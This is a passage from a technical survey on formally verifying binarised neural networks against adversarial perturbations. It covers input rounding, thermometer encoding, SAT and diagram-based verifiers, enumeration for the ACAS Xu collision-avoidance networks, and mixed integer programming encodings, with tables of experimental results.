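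Evenly spaced thresholds can also miss the boundary between classes. Chen and colleagues give the example of one-pixel images whose brightness is near 0.6 in one class and near 1 in the other. Rounding to 0 or 1 turns both classes into 1, although a threshold at 0.8 would separate them perfectly. They therefore also tried levels chosen from the training data. On Fashion-MNIST, two such levels raised accuracy from 86.4 to 87.9 per cent, and accuracy under attack from 41 to 52 per cent. On the other datasets, they gave no clear advantage. Later work on logic gate networks made the thresholds trainable.

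### BNNs against real-valued networks

Jia and Rinard compared their BNNs with results that Xiao and colleagues had published for real-valued networks of the same architectures. The small network has two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, and the large network has four convolutional layers and three fully connected layers. The times are averages per image and include the time spent writing the formula. The solver had at most 120 seconds per image.

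| Images and bound | Network | Time, BNN | Time, real-valued | Verifiable accuracy, BNN | Verifiable accuracy, real-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | small | 0.016 s | 5.5 s | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | large | 0.112 s | 157 s | 91.7% | 95.6% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | small | 0.015 s | 7.1 s | 66.4% | 80.7% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | large | 0.118 s | 204 s | 77.6% | 59.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | small | 0.027 s | 66 s | 26.1% | 45.9% |
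| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | large | 0.175 s | 366 s | 30.5% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | small | 0.033 s | 61 s | 18.9% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | large | 0.178 s | 422 s | 22.6% | 19.8% |

Verification was between 338 and 2,441 times faster for the BNNs, and no check timed out. Solving took only a small part of the total time. For the large CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, EEV took 0.169 seconds to write the formula and 0.009 seconds to solve it.

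The real-valued network has the higher verifiable accuracy in six of the eight rows, by up to 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10, so Jia and Rinard are generous in calling the results comparable in most cases. In the two rows where the BNN leads, the real-valued verifier failed to finish on 24.1 and 5.4 per cent of the images, which do not count as proved. If the real-valued networks were robust on all of those images, their verifiable accuracy would be 83.7 and 25.2 per cent, higher than that of the BNNs. The BNNs may therefore lead in these rows more because they are faster to verify than because they are more robust.

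The BNNs also make more mistakes on unchanged images. At ε = 2/255, the large BNN classifies 47 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 61 per cent for the real-valued network. Rounding probably explains little of this gap, because Chen and colleagues lost little accuracy at a similar step. The binary weights and activations, and the measures that make the network easy to verify, are more likely causes.

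### Sparsity, small counts and a custom solver

EEV combined the coarse grid with three other changes, each with a large effect of its own. The next table shows average solving times for MNIST networks on 40 test images, with a limit of one hour per image.

| Change | Network | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method for removing weights | small | 756 s | 0.002 s |
| Penalty on large counts | large, trained for ε = 0.3 | 2,443 s | 0.005 s |
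| Custom solver instead of MiniSat | large, ordinary training | 226 s | 0.66 s |

BinMask, the new method for removing weights, gives each weight a second trainable number that determines whether the weight stays in the network. BinMask and the older method of setting small weights to zero each removed about four fifths of the small network's weights, but the older method took most of them from one large, fully connected layer. It removed only 16 per cent of the weights in the first layer, while BinMask removed 91 per cent. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights all over the image, so each remaining weight there appears in many constraints.

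The penalty on large counts applies to the bound b in each neuron's cardinality constraint. If at most three inputs may be true, a solver can determine that the condition has failed as soon as it finds a fourth. If b is 150, it may have to assign values to hundreds of inputs before it can draw any conclusion. The penalty lowered the average b in the large MNIST network from 148 to 2.7, but it also lowered accuracy on unchanged images from 98.9 to 96.3 per cent.

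The custom solver, MiniSatCS, extends the standard solver MiniSat. It stores each cardinality constraint directly, so it needs no counters made of helper variables. For each constraint, it tracks how many inputs are known to be true and how many are known to be false. When these totals determine the neuron's output, or when a known output determines the remaining inputs, the solver sets those values directly. It was faster than the four alternatives in every case Jia and Rinard tested.

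All these MNIST networks used the same step of 0.61, but verification still timed out on 65 per cent of the images for the large network without the penalty. A coarse grid was therefore not enough to make verification easy. Jia and Rinard did not vary only the step s in any of their experiments, so we don't know how much of the speed comes from it.

There is some indirect evidence that the number of free variables matters. With the large MNIST network trained for ε = 0.1, raising the bound in the check from 0.1 to 0.3 made solving about 50 times slower, from 0.0025 to 0.127 seconds. The larger bound adds free variables because more pixels can cross a threshold, while the network and the grid stay the same. But it also allows attacks that change the later layers more, so the slowdown does not isolate the effect of the extra variables.

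### Running the network on every possible input

If a network has few inputs, rounding them can make a solver unnecessary. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) applies this idea to ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers compute a table that scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to "strong left", for millions of situations. The two-gigabyte table is too large for practical flight control systems, so they train 45 small networks to reproduce it in 2.4 megabytes.

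Each network has five inputs. Jia and Rinard put a rounding layer in front of it that replaces each input with the nearest value in the table.

| Input | Levels | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft | 32, unevenly spaced | 31 |
| Direction of the other aircraft | 41 | 40 |
| Heading of the other aircraft | 41 | 40 |
| Own speed | 4 | 3 |
| Speed of the other aircraft | 4 | 3 |
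| All five together | 860,672 combinations | 117 |

The network was trained only on situations from the table, and rounding leaves those unchanged, so the network needs no retraining. In flight, it gives the advice for the nearest situation in the table. Earlier simulations by the networks' developers had shown that such advice avoids collisions effectively. The rounding layer adds about 2 per cent to the running time.

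To verify the rounded network, a program runs it on all 860,672 combinations and stores the results, which it can then search to check any requirement that links inputs to outputs. The original training data were not public, so Jia and Rinard trained two networks with an open-source version of the system. The small one had five hidden layers of 50 neurons and agreed with the table on 96.9 per cent of entries. The large one had seven layers of 100 neurons and agreed on 98.5 per cent. On a single processor core, the small network got through the full run in 0.384 seconds and the large one in 0.866.

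For comparison, they checked one requirement with ReluVal, a verifier that calculates with intervals of real numbers. The network had to advise "strong left" when another aircraft was close on a certain course, even if the previous advice was "weak right". ReluVal took 0.622 seconds for the small network and 171.239 seconds for the large one, using several cores. Only 60 of the grid's combinations fall within the requirement's input range, and running either network on those took 0.002 seconds.

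However, ReluVal proved a different statement, because it covered every real-valued input in the range for a network without rounding. The shortcut with 60 combinations can also miss values at the edges of the range. The requirement covers directions from −0.4 to −0.14 radians, and the grid has values at −0.471, −0.314 and −0.157. A direction of −0.4 rounds to −0.471, which is outside the range, so a complete proof has to check that value too. Jia and Rinard include such values in their formal definition, but describe the 60 combinations as those inside the range. Running the network on the whole grid avoids the problem and takes less than a second.

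### Why enumeration stops working

In thermometer encoding, the aircraft grid would need 117 indicators. These have 2¹¹⁷ settings, or about 1.7 × 10³⁵, of which only 860,672 are valid. Enumeration covers only the valid settings, so it needs no validity constraint. It also works for any type of network, including these two, whose real-valued weights and activations would take a very large Boolean formula to represent.

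The running time depends on the number of cells, which multiplies with every added input. The large network processed about a million cells per second. Adding one input with 41 levels would raise the time from 0.866 seconds to 36 seconds, adding three would raise it to almost 17 hours, and adding five would raise it to over three years. For MNIST images, three levels per pixel give 3⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10³⁷⁴.

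A robustness check around one image involves far fewer cells, because most pixels may be unable to cross a threshold. Chen and colleagues used this to prove robustness for MNIST networks with two levels per pixel. Their program finds the levels that each pixel can reach and runs the network on every combination. It stops without a result if the number of combinations exceeds a limit, which was between 2²⁵ and 2³⁰, depending on ε.

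| ε | Proved robust | Too many combinations | Some combination misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97.4% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| 0.10 | 96.4% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.15 | 69.0% | 29.2% | 1.8% |
| 0.20 | 25.0% | 74.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.30 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0.02% |

At ε = 0.1, this simple method proves more images robust than either EEV or the real-valued verifier in the earlier comparison. At ε = 0.3, it proves almost no images robust, while EEV reaches 77.6 per cent with its large network. Chen and colleagues estimate that an attack can move about 47 of the 784 pixels in a typical MNIST image to the other level, which gives 2⁴⁷, or about 140 trillion, combinations. Enumeration has to try each one, whereas a SAT solver can rule out large groups of them at once.

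A complete check of the aircraft grid covers only single decisions, but a collision depends on a sequence of decisions, with the aircraft moving in between. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) extends the method to such sequences by rounding the positions and speeds of the aircraft. The analysis starts from collisions and works backwards through the states that could have led to them, which reduces the number of cases to examine. The early prototype's networks failed this check.

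### When a proof covers the deployed system

A proof by rounding applies to the rounding layer and the network together. If an engineer verifies both but installs only the network, the proof does not cover inputs between the grid points. The aircraft grid, for instance, has speeds of 100 and 150. The check establishes what the network advises at those two speeds, and the rounding layer extends the result to the speeds between them. Without that layer, the network might give dangerous advice at 125.

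The same applies to EEV, whose proofs cover every real-valued image within the perturbation bound only because the deployed network rounds its inputs too. Verifying a binarised copy of a trained network is no substitute for verifying the original. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues note in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) that converting a network to a BNN generally changes the inputs on which it violates a requirement.

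Computer arithmetic can also make the deployed network behave differently from the verified one. Programs store decimal numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. In one common number format, working from left to right and rounding down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a verifier can be correct about a network's exact mathematical function and still be wrong about the program that runs it. They also built networks whose behaviour changes under the precision or order of operations of a particular machine, and every verifier they tested failed to detect this.

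Enumeration avoids the problem if it runs on the deployed program itself, or on an exact simulation of it, as Jia and Rinard recommend. Their experiment ran the networks in large batches on a workstation. A flight computer that processes one input at a time might add numbers in a different order, so a real certification would have to repeat the enumeration on that computer. The program also has to be deterministic, because one run per input is not enough if the order of addition can change between runs.

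BNNs are less exposed to such errors. Their neurons add small whole numbers, which common number formats can sum exactly in any order. Decimals still enter when the input is rounded and when each sum is batch-normalised. A pixel in an 8-bit image has only 256 possible values, so a developer can check how each one is rounded. After the sum, the deployed program can avoid decimals by comparing the sum with the same whole-number threshold as the formula uses. Szász and colleagues mention a related option for other networks, fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit.

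### Grid resolution when counting unsafe inputs

A grid can also be used only to measure how often a network fails, without being part of the network. Marzari and colleagues use one to count the inputs that violate a requirement. Their exact method uses a verifier to check whether the permitted region contains any input that violates the requirement, and then whether it contains any that satisfies it. If it contains both, the program cuts the region in half and repeats the checks on each half. It stops when every part is entirely safe or entirely unsafe.

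In one example, a small network has two inputs between 0 and 1. With two decimal digits per input, the grid has 101 × 101 = 10,201 points, and 8,951 of them (87.7 per cent) violate the requirement. The exact method did not finish within 24 hours for networks with five inputs.

The faster version estimates the share of unsafe inputs. It samples unsafe inputs, cuts the region so that about half of them lie on each side, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the remaining part is small enough to count exactly. Doubling the count once for every cut gives an estimate for the whole region. The program lowers each estimate slightly and keeps the smallest result from 350 runs, which gives a lower limit that is correct with probability of at least 99 per cent. Counting the safe inputs in the same way gives an upper limit.

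Marzari and colleagues tested three grid resolutions on ACAS Xu networks. The requirement was that "clear of conflict" not get the highest score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

| Decimal digits per input | Average gap between the limits | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.8 percentage points | 213 minutes |
| 3 | 2.8 percentage points | 242 minutes |
| 5 | 2.2 percentage points | 315 minutes |

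With one digit, the result is almost useless because a network could violate the requirement on anywhere from a tenth to two thirds of the inputs. Using three digits narrows this range to less than a twentieth and takes 14 per cent more time. Two more digits add another 30 per cent to the time and improve the result only slightly.

The time grows slowly because this method does not use a separate variable for each threshold. An input that ranges from 0 to 1 has 11 levels at one decimal place and 100,001 at five. Thermometer encoding would need 100,000 indicators for the finer grid, but a program that keeps halving the range reaches a single level in 17 steps. Marzari and colleagues add that their method could work without a grid if the underlying verifier handled continuous inputs. Unlike in EEV, a coarse grid here leaves the network and its accuracy unchanged but makes the answer less precise.

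### Thermometer encoding as a defence

In 2018, two years before EEV, Buckman, Roy and colleagues proposed thermometer encoding as a defence against attacks in *Thermometer Encoding*. They argued that neural networks are easy to fool because they respond almost linearly to small changes, and that an encoding with sudden steps would break this pattern. They reported that it raised accuracy under the strongest known attack from 93.2 to 94.3 per cent on MNIST and from 50.0 to 79.2 per cent on CIFAR-10.

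Within months, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that the defence had mainly disabled the attacks used to test it. These attacks follow the gradient, which measures how the network's output responds to a small change in each pixel. A thermometer code does not change until the pixel crosses a threshold, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives an attacker no direction to follow. Buckman and colleagues had designed an attack for these codes, but it was weak.

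Athalye and colleagues computed the network's output with the real code and used a smooth approximation of it only to calculate the gradient. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255).

| Network | Under the original attack | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding, trained on attacked images | 80% | 30% |

Training on attacked images without thermometer encoding gave about 50 per cent accuracy, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attributed this to the training, which had prepared the network only for the weak attack. The original tests had already contained a warning sign. Attacked images made for a different network reduced accuracy to 67 per cent, while attacks with full access to the defended network reduced it only to 80 per cent, although full access should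 have made them at least as effective.

Chen and colleagues found, using an attack of the same kind, that coarse rounding does protect some networks. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, rounding to two levels raised the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network under attack from 0 to 81 per cent. Nearly all pixels in these images are close to black or white, so few can cross the threshold. Colours in CIFAR-10 photographs are not clustered in this way. Widely spaced levels merge colours that the network needs to distinguish, and closely spaced levels leave many pixels near a threshold. A CIFAR-10 network already trained on attacks gained less than two percentage points from rounding at any number of levels.

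All these figures come from attacks, so a better attack could still lower them. An exact verifier gives the true value, which Jia and Rinard found can be much lower. When they trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked images with the usual gradient approximation for BNNs, it classified 22.8 per cent of the test images correctly under attack at ε = 8/255, but EEV proved that only 11.1 per cent were robust. A better approximation made the training attacks more effective and raised the proved share to 20.1 per cent. For the final network, they also trained on misleading images that the verifier had found where the gradient attack had failed, and the proved share rose to 22.6 per cent.

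## Building smaller diagrams, 2021 to 2025

A coarse grid keeps the number of indicators low, but some features need several thresholds. A designer can still shrink the structure that a program builds from the indicators. *BDD4BNN*, a tool from 2021, compiles a BNN into OBDDs that cover only a chosen region of inputs, such as all images within a few pixel flips of a given image.

### Compiling one region at a time

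The tool first turns every neuron into a cardinality constraint, as the SAT encoders do, and then builds a diagram for each constraint. For example, if a neuron outputs 1 when at least three of its six inputs agree with their weights, its diagram is a grid with three rows and four columns. An evaluation starts at the top left and moves down one row for each agreement and right one column for each disagreement. The neuron outputs 1 if the evaluation leaves the grid at the bottom and 0 if it leaves at the right. Because the shape is known in advance, the tool can write down the 3 × 4 = 12 tests directly instead of combining smaller diagrams.

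The output layer chooses a class if its score is higher than that of every other class. Comparing two classes is again a cardinality constraint, because inputs to which both classes give the same weight cancel out. With ten classes, there are nine constraints per class, or 90 in all. The tool builds one diagram per class, containing the inputs in the region that the network assigns to that class.

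The region "at most r pixels differ from this image" is also a cardinality constraint, so it too has a small diagram. The slow step is joining the region with all the neurons of a layer. For each neuron, the program adds an output variable and a condition that this variable is true exactly when the neuron's constraint holds. It then joins these conditions with "and". In preliminary tests, joining each half of the layer separately and then combining the halves was about twice as fast as adding one neuron at a time, although the final diagram is the same.

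Next, the program finds which output patterns the region can produce and uses this set as the region for the following layer. A layer of 50 neurons has 2⁵⁰ possible output patterns, but an image and its close neighbours produce only a small fraction of them, and the later diagrams don't need to cover the rest. If the user then allows one more flip, the program compiles only the added images and joins the result to the old diagrams with "or".

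### Where compilation fails

The developers trained twelve BNNs on MNIST digits at sizes from 3 × 3 to 28 × 28 pixels, with each pixel binarised to one bit. They gave each compilation eight hours on one processor core. For the larger networks, they compiled regions around ten images, one per digit. The table shows average times for five of these networks.

| Pixels | Hidden layers | Accuracy | 4 flips | 5 flips | 6 flips |
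|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 10 | 49% | 0.1 s | 0.7 s | 3 s |
| 100 | 50 | 73% | 109 s | 2,293 s | 17,811 s, 5 of 10 failed |
| 100 | 100 | 75% | 653 s | 17,399 s, 1 of 10 failed | all failed |
| 784 | 30, 50, 50, 50 | 88% | 7 s | 12 s | 238 s |
| 784 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 87% | 17 s | 403 s | 11,058 s, 1 of 10 failed |

The networks with 784 pixels were easier to compile than those with 100, although six flips reach about 319 trillion images in the larger format and only 1.3 billion in the smaller one. This is probably because six flips change a neuron's number of agreements by at most six, and with 784 inputs that number is usually further from the neuron's threshold. More neurons therefore keep the same output throughout the region and add nothing to the diagram. Doubling the hidden layer from 50 to 100 neurons, however, made compilation six to eight times slower at four and five flips.

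Shih's method, which learns a diagram through queries, took 403 seconds at six flips for a network with 64 inputs, five hidden neurons and two classes. BDD4BNN took about three seconds for a network with 64 inputs, ten hidden neurons and ten classes. The newer tool was faster on the larger problem, but the networks differ, so these times don't measure the speed-up.

The developers also compared their exact counts of misclassified images with estimates from NPAQ, an earlier tool based on approximate counting. BDD4BNN was 5 to 1,340 times faster. NPAQ's estimates are guaranteed to be within a factor of 1.8 of the true count at least 80 per cent of the time. In this comparison 89 of 115 (77 per cent) were, and chance could explain the shortfall. However, one of the exact averages looks wrong. For a network with hidden layers of 100 and 50 neurons, it implies that 97 per cent of the images within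 four flips are misclassified. According to a separate table of safe distances for the same network, the share is no more than 3 per cent for four of the ten images, so the average cannot be 97 per cent.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*, extended the tool to use several processor cores. Parallelising individual diagram operations and the compilation of a layer's parts helped considerably with large networks and regions, but constructing the diagrams for the whole network in parallel did not. The largest networks had 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons, the same as in 2021.

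### Adding levels to the region

BDD4BNN has been used with one bit per pixel, but its design would suit several thresholds. The validity constraint could become part of the region. For a feature with k ≥ 2 thresholds, tested from the lowest up, the constraint takes 2k − 2 tests, so 784 pixels with seven thresholds each would need 9,408 tests. The program would then remove impossible codes, and indicators that the perturbation bound cannot change, before joining any neurons.

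The indicators that remain are the problem. A limit of six flips excludes nearly all combinations of pixels, whereas a perturbation bound lets every pixel within reach of a threshold move at once. The closest experiments are those in which BDD4BNN compiled a network for all possible inputs:

| Inputs, all free | Hidden layers | Nodes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 288 | almost 0 |
| 16 | 32 | 18,864 | 0.8 s |
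| 36 | 15, 10 | 153 million | 3 hours |
| 64 | 10 | – | over 8 hours |

Chen and colleagues estimate that an attack with ε = 0.3 can move about 47 pixels of a typical MNIST image across a single threshold. This is between the 36 free inputs that took three hours and the 64 that were too many. If each of the 47 pixels could cross two thresholds, there would be 94 free indicators and 3⁴⁷, or about 2.7 × 10²², valid settings. A network with 784 inputs might still be easier than expected from these figures, because some of its neurons would stay constant.

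### Growing an aligned diagram

The grid of tests works only if all weights are +1 or −1. For neurons with real-valued weights, *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions*, by Tang, Hatano and Takimoto, uses an aligned diagram, which relaxes the rules of an OBDD by allowing a variable to be tested again at a greater depth. All nodes at the same depth still test the same variable, as in an OBDD without skipped levels.

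The program builds the diagram by boosting, a machine learning method that combines many weak classifiers into an accurate one. Here, each weak classifier is a single input of the neuron. The program lists all 2ⁿ settings of the n inputs with the neuron's output for each, then adds one layer of tests at a time. For each layer, it picks the input that best separates the remaining settings with output 1 from those with output 0 across the whole bottom layer, and splits every node there by that input. If all settings at a new node have the same output, the node becomes a terminal. The program then merges nodes with a similar share of ones, even if they represent different functions. Merging loses information, so a later layer may have to test the same input again. The program stops when the diagram gives the right output for every setting.

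The guaranteed size depends on the neuron's margin ρ. With inputs written as −1 and +1, ρ is the smallest distance between the weighted sum and the threshold, divided by the sum of the absolute weights. If several sets of weights define the same function, the set with the largest margin counts. For the neuron A + B − C from the first section, the possible sums are −3, −1, 1 and 3, the threshold can lie at 0, and ρ is 1/3. The diagram has size

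O((n²/ρ⁴) ln(1/ρ)),

and building it takes time proportional to 2ⁿ times a polynomial in 1/ρ.

This guarantee is weaker than it looks because n limits how large ρ can be. If flipping an input can ever change the neuron's output, that input's weight must be at least a share ρ of the total. If every one of the n inputs can change the output, their shares add up to the total, so ρ is at most 1/n and n²/ρ⁴ is at least n⁶. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, this is larger than the older limit of 2^(n/2) until n reaches about 75. At that size the neuron has 2⁷⁵ input settings, too many to list.

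Adding thresholds increases n and reduces ρ. With seven thresholds per feature, the neuron "at least 5 of 10" becomes "at least 35 of 70", and its margin falls from 1/10 to 1/70. This multiplies n²/ρ⁴ by 7⁶, or about 118,000, while the neuron's actual OBDD grows only 42-fold. The list of settings grows from 1,024 to about 1.2 × 10²¹. A program could list only the 1.07 billion valid codes, because the diagram may give any output for the rest, and this would reduce the running time in proportion. The margin would stay at 1/70, however, because neighbouring levels would still differ in only one indicator.

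The case for aligned diagrams therefore rests on experiments, and these used black-and-white pixels. Tang and colleagues trained ten small convolutional networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones in images of 16 × 16 pixels. A neuron in the first layer reads nine pixels, so its list has only 512 rows. They turned the diagrams into circuits, joined the circuits, and used a solver to find how many pixels have to flip before the predicted digit changes. Averaged over the ten networks, their figures are:

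| Diagrams for the neurons | Gates in the joined circuit | Time for the robustness check |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 3,226 | 4,908 s |
| Older boosting method, not aligned | 4,283 | 7,654 s |
| OBDD, best of 100 random orders | 5,093 | 6,412 s |

Aligned diagrams needed 37 per cent fewer gates and 23 per cent less time than OBDDs. On individual networks, the savings ranged from 15 to 61 per cent for gates and from 15 to 31 per cent for time. These savings are useful, but if the diagrams grew exponentially, adding even one threshold per pixel would outweigh them.

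Tang and colleagues also report far larger circuits, averaging about 45,000 gates, for the integer-weight method of Shi and colleagues at two digits of precision. This comparison is doubtful because its diagrams were probably not reduced. At four digits, seven of the ten networks have exactly 57,511 gates, whereas reduced diagrams would differ from one network to another.

### Solving without expanding the neurons

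Jia and Rinard's solver, MiniSatCS, stores each neuron as a single constraint, but when it finds no attack, users have to trust that it searched correctly. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, SAT 2025) presents a solver that also writes a proof.

Suppose a neuron's output D is true exactly when at least two of "A", "not B" and "C" hold. If D is false, A and C cannot both be true. When the solver uses this fact, it records the clause "not A or not C" and the neuron it came from. A separate program, formally proved correct down to its machine code, then repeats every recorded step to check it. These checks exposed a mistake in how the solver handled some neurons with a false output. The mistake would have been hard to find by ordinary testing.

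The same solver can estimate how many inputs fool the network. It adds random parity conditions, each of which removes about half of the remaining solutions, until few enough remain to list. If 20 conditions leave 50 solutions, the estimate is 50 × 2²⁰, or about 52 million. With the settings used in the experiments, the estimate has at least an 80 per cent chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number. The checker confirms that the listed solutions are real and that the solver has missed none.

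Yang and colleagues tested 960 robustness problems with true/false inputs, in which an attack may flip a limited number of bits. No attack succeeds in 125 of them. The table shows how many answers each method produced and checked within the time limits of 500 seconds for a proof and 5,000 seconds for a count.

| Task | Neurons stored whole | Neurons expanded into clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Proving that no attack exists | 124 of 125 | 77 of 125 |
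| Estimating the number of attacks | 827 of 960 | 41 of 960 |

On problems that both methods finished, storing neurons whole was 9 times faster for proofs and 218 times faster for counts. The gap is wider for counts because a certificate has to record the value of every variable, including helper variables, in each listed solution. Without proofs, the new solver was about twice as fast as MiniSatCS.

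More thresholds would enlarge these formulas only modestly. A neuron that reads 784 pixels with seven thresholds each would be one constraint over 5,488 indicators, while a sequential counter for it could need 15 million helper variables. The validity constraint would add 4,704 clauses of two literals each. Solving time could still grow exponentially, and the experiments used only one bit per input, so they don't show how fast. A certificate starts from the formula, so it couldn't reveal that someone entered a threshold wrongly when translating the network.

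### Variable order and chain reduction

Each feature has its own run of thermometer indicators, and diagram programs could use this grouping in ways that are not specific to neural networks, such as in choosing the variable order. Keeping each feature's indicators together, sorted by threshold, preserves the size limits that depend on the number of levels rather than the number of settings, and leaves far fewer orders to search. The five pairs of staircases then need 72 nodes, the same as with interleaved indicators, if the two features of each pair are adjacent and the diagram may give any output on invalid codes.

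For a BNN, the variable order matters only once a program combines neurons. BDD4BNN calls a good order crucial, but its main experiments don't vary the order. Tang and colleagues tried random orders only on single neurons.

Chain reduction, which Bryant proposed in 2018, replaces a run of consecutive tests with a single node if their "true" exits all lead to the same place. For example, if an attack cannot raise a black pixel to any of its seven thresholds, the diagram of the region has to check that all seven indicators are false. This takes seven tests, each with a "true" exit to output 0. Chain reduction merges them into one node, which can also cover the indicators of neighbouring pixels if those are black too.

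Chain reduction does not shrink the diagram for the validity constraint. A thermometer code can change from ones to zeros at any threshold, so the diagram must be able to enter the run of zeros at any point. For seven thresholds, it needs 12 nodes with or without chain reduction. A chain can replace at most as many tests as there are indicator variables, so chain reduction can shrink a diagram by at most that factor, which is not enough to undo exponential growth.

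*XBDD* (Gan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) might shrink the diagrams of individual neurons. It lets parts of a diagram share nodes if they differ only in which inputs are negated, and records the negations on the edges. On standard test circuits, it used up to 93 per cent fewer nodes and up to 61 per cent less memory than CUDD, the package on which BDD4BNN was built. Construction times ranged from 24 per cent shorter to 41 per cent longer. Two BNN neurons with the same number of inputs and the same bound differ only in such negations, so they could share one grid of tests. The benefit might disappear when a program joins the neurons, because they take the same inputs with different negations.

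The network compilers described so far used one bit per pixel and ordinary diagrams. Their experiments therefore did not test a grouped order or chain reduction on a network that reads thermometer codes, and the possible savings are known only from calculation.

### The objection from QVIP

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) write in *QVIP* that diagram-based methods "can hardly be extended" to networks with several bits per value, because such networks have too large a space of possible values. They include all five developers of BDD4BNN, so they know the difficulties first-hand, but they give the objection in a single sentence without an experiment.

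The argument about diagram size is convincing for networks whose weights and activations have several bits. A BNN neuron with 784 inputs has a diagram of at most 154,056 tests. If the inputs are 8-bit pixels and the weights are whole numbers of up to 32 in absolute value, Woelfel's limit of m²wd is about 157 million, leaving out constant factors. That diagram compares the sum with only one threshold. A neuron with a 6-bit output has up to 64 output values and needs up to 63 such comparisons, and the program would still have to join the diagrams of all the neurons.

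The objection is weaker for networks like those of Jia and Rinard, where pixels have several levels but weights and activations stay binary, so only the first layer changes. With seven thresholds per pixel, a neuron that reads 784 pixels has at most 7.5 million tests, and far fewer once the program removes the indicators for thresholds that the pixels cannot cross. If 47 pixels can each cross two thresholds, at most 2,256 tests remain. Ji and Darwiche's circuits for random forests also stayed small with hundreds of levels per feature, so having many levels does not by itself make a representation large.

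Joining the neurons is the harder part, and BDD4BNN failed at it even with one bit per input, when 64 inputs were free to vary and the network had only ten hidden neurons. The evidence therefore supports a somewhat different objection, that diagrams reach their limit when many indicators can change at once and many hidden neurons respond to them. Extra thresholds add little difficulty unless they are within reach of an attack, but joining the neurons is already too hard for most networks of useful accuracy even without them.

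Zhang and colleagues avoid this difficulty in QVIP by giving each pixel a whole-number variable and using an integer programming solver to search for attacks. Their MNIST networks classify about 97 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 88 per cent for the best network in the BDD4BNN experiments. QVIP decided most robustness problems for the networks with one hidden layer, including many in which every pixel could change by up to 30 of 255 grey levels. However, QVIP determines only whether an attack exists, so it cannot replace a diagram for someone who needs the exact number of misclassified images.

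## Verifying without binarising the inputs, 2020 to 2026

Other verifiers also avoid indicators by representing the inputs as integers, as QVIP does, or as real numbers. For a network with 784 input pixels and 256 brightness levels per pixel, a full thermometer encoding uses 199,920 indicators, while these methods use 784 numerical variables. They must still determine whether each neuron outputs +1 or −1, so most of the search is over neuron outputs instead of input values.

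### One yes/no variable per neuron

A mixed integer program is a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers and others can be real. *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks* (Lazarus and Kochenderfer, 2022) expresses every part of a BNN in this form. Weighted sums and batch normalisation are already linear equations, so only the sign function needs a yes/no variable.

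Let s be the weighted sum that enters a neuron and z its output. Let l and u be a lower and an upper limit on s, with l below zero and u above it. The neuron gets a variable β, which is 0 or 1, and three conditions:

z = 1 − 2β

lβ ≤ s

s ≤ u(1 − β)

If β is 0, the output is +1 and s must lie between 0 and u. If β is 1, the output is −1 and s must lie between l and 0.

Take a neuron that outputs +1 when x + y ≥ 1, the condition that thresholds on x and y could only approximate by a staircase. Suppose x = 0.7, y = 0.5 and the perturbation bound is 0.15. Then s = x + y − 1 can range from −0.1 to 0.5, and the last two conditions become

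−0.1β ≤ x + y − 1 ≤ 0.5(1 − β).

Setting β to 1 leaves only the inputs on or below the diagonal, such as x = 0.55 and y = 0.35, for which the neuron changes its output. With a bound of 0.05, s stays between 0.1 and 0.3, so the neuron is constant and needs no variable. The program represents the diagonal exactly, with one yes/no variable and no thresholds.

In later layers, where all inputs are +1 or −1, a neuron with k inputs has a sum between −k and k. This limit does not hold for real-valued inputs, so in the first layer the encoder has to add up the ranges of the individual inputs, as in the example.

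As in the SAT encodings, the encoder adds the permitted input region and the condition for a wrong output, so any solution is a counterexample. Once the solver has chosen a value for every β, only linear inequalities remain, and it can check those in polynomial time, but h undecided neurons can lead to 2ʰ cases. The solver avoids many of them by first solving a relaxation, in which each β may be any number from 0 to 1. If the relaxation has no solution, the solver can discard all the cases at once.

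When s is exactly 0, the network outputs +1, but the three conditions allow either output. A proof is still valid because the conditions only add a case, but a counterexample could be false, so the user should check it by running the network on it.

Lazarus and Kochenderfer tested a BNN that classified 95.6 per cent of MNIST test images correctly. They proved 88.2 per cent of the images robust at ε = 0.1, in 0.22 seconds on average, and 61.8 per cent at ε = 0.3. They had first turned every pixel black or white, so these results do not show how the method performs on continuous inputs.

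A second experiment did use continuous inputs, to check part of one requirement for ACAS Xu, the aircraft system, with both speeds fixed. The solver took 2.4 seconds to find that a BNN with full-precision inputs violated the requirement. Proving that the requirement held took 5.7 seconds for a BNN with 8-bit inputs and 41 seconds for a real-valued network. Because the three networks differ and did not all satisfy the requirement, these times are weak evidence of how continuous inputs affect solving time.

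### Splitting neurons and following sets

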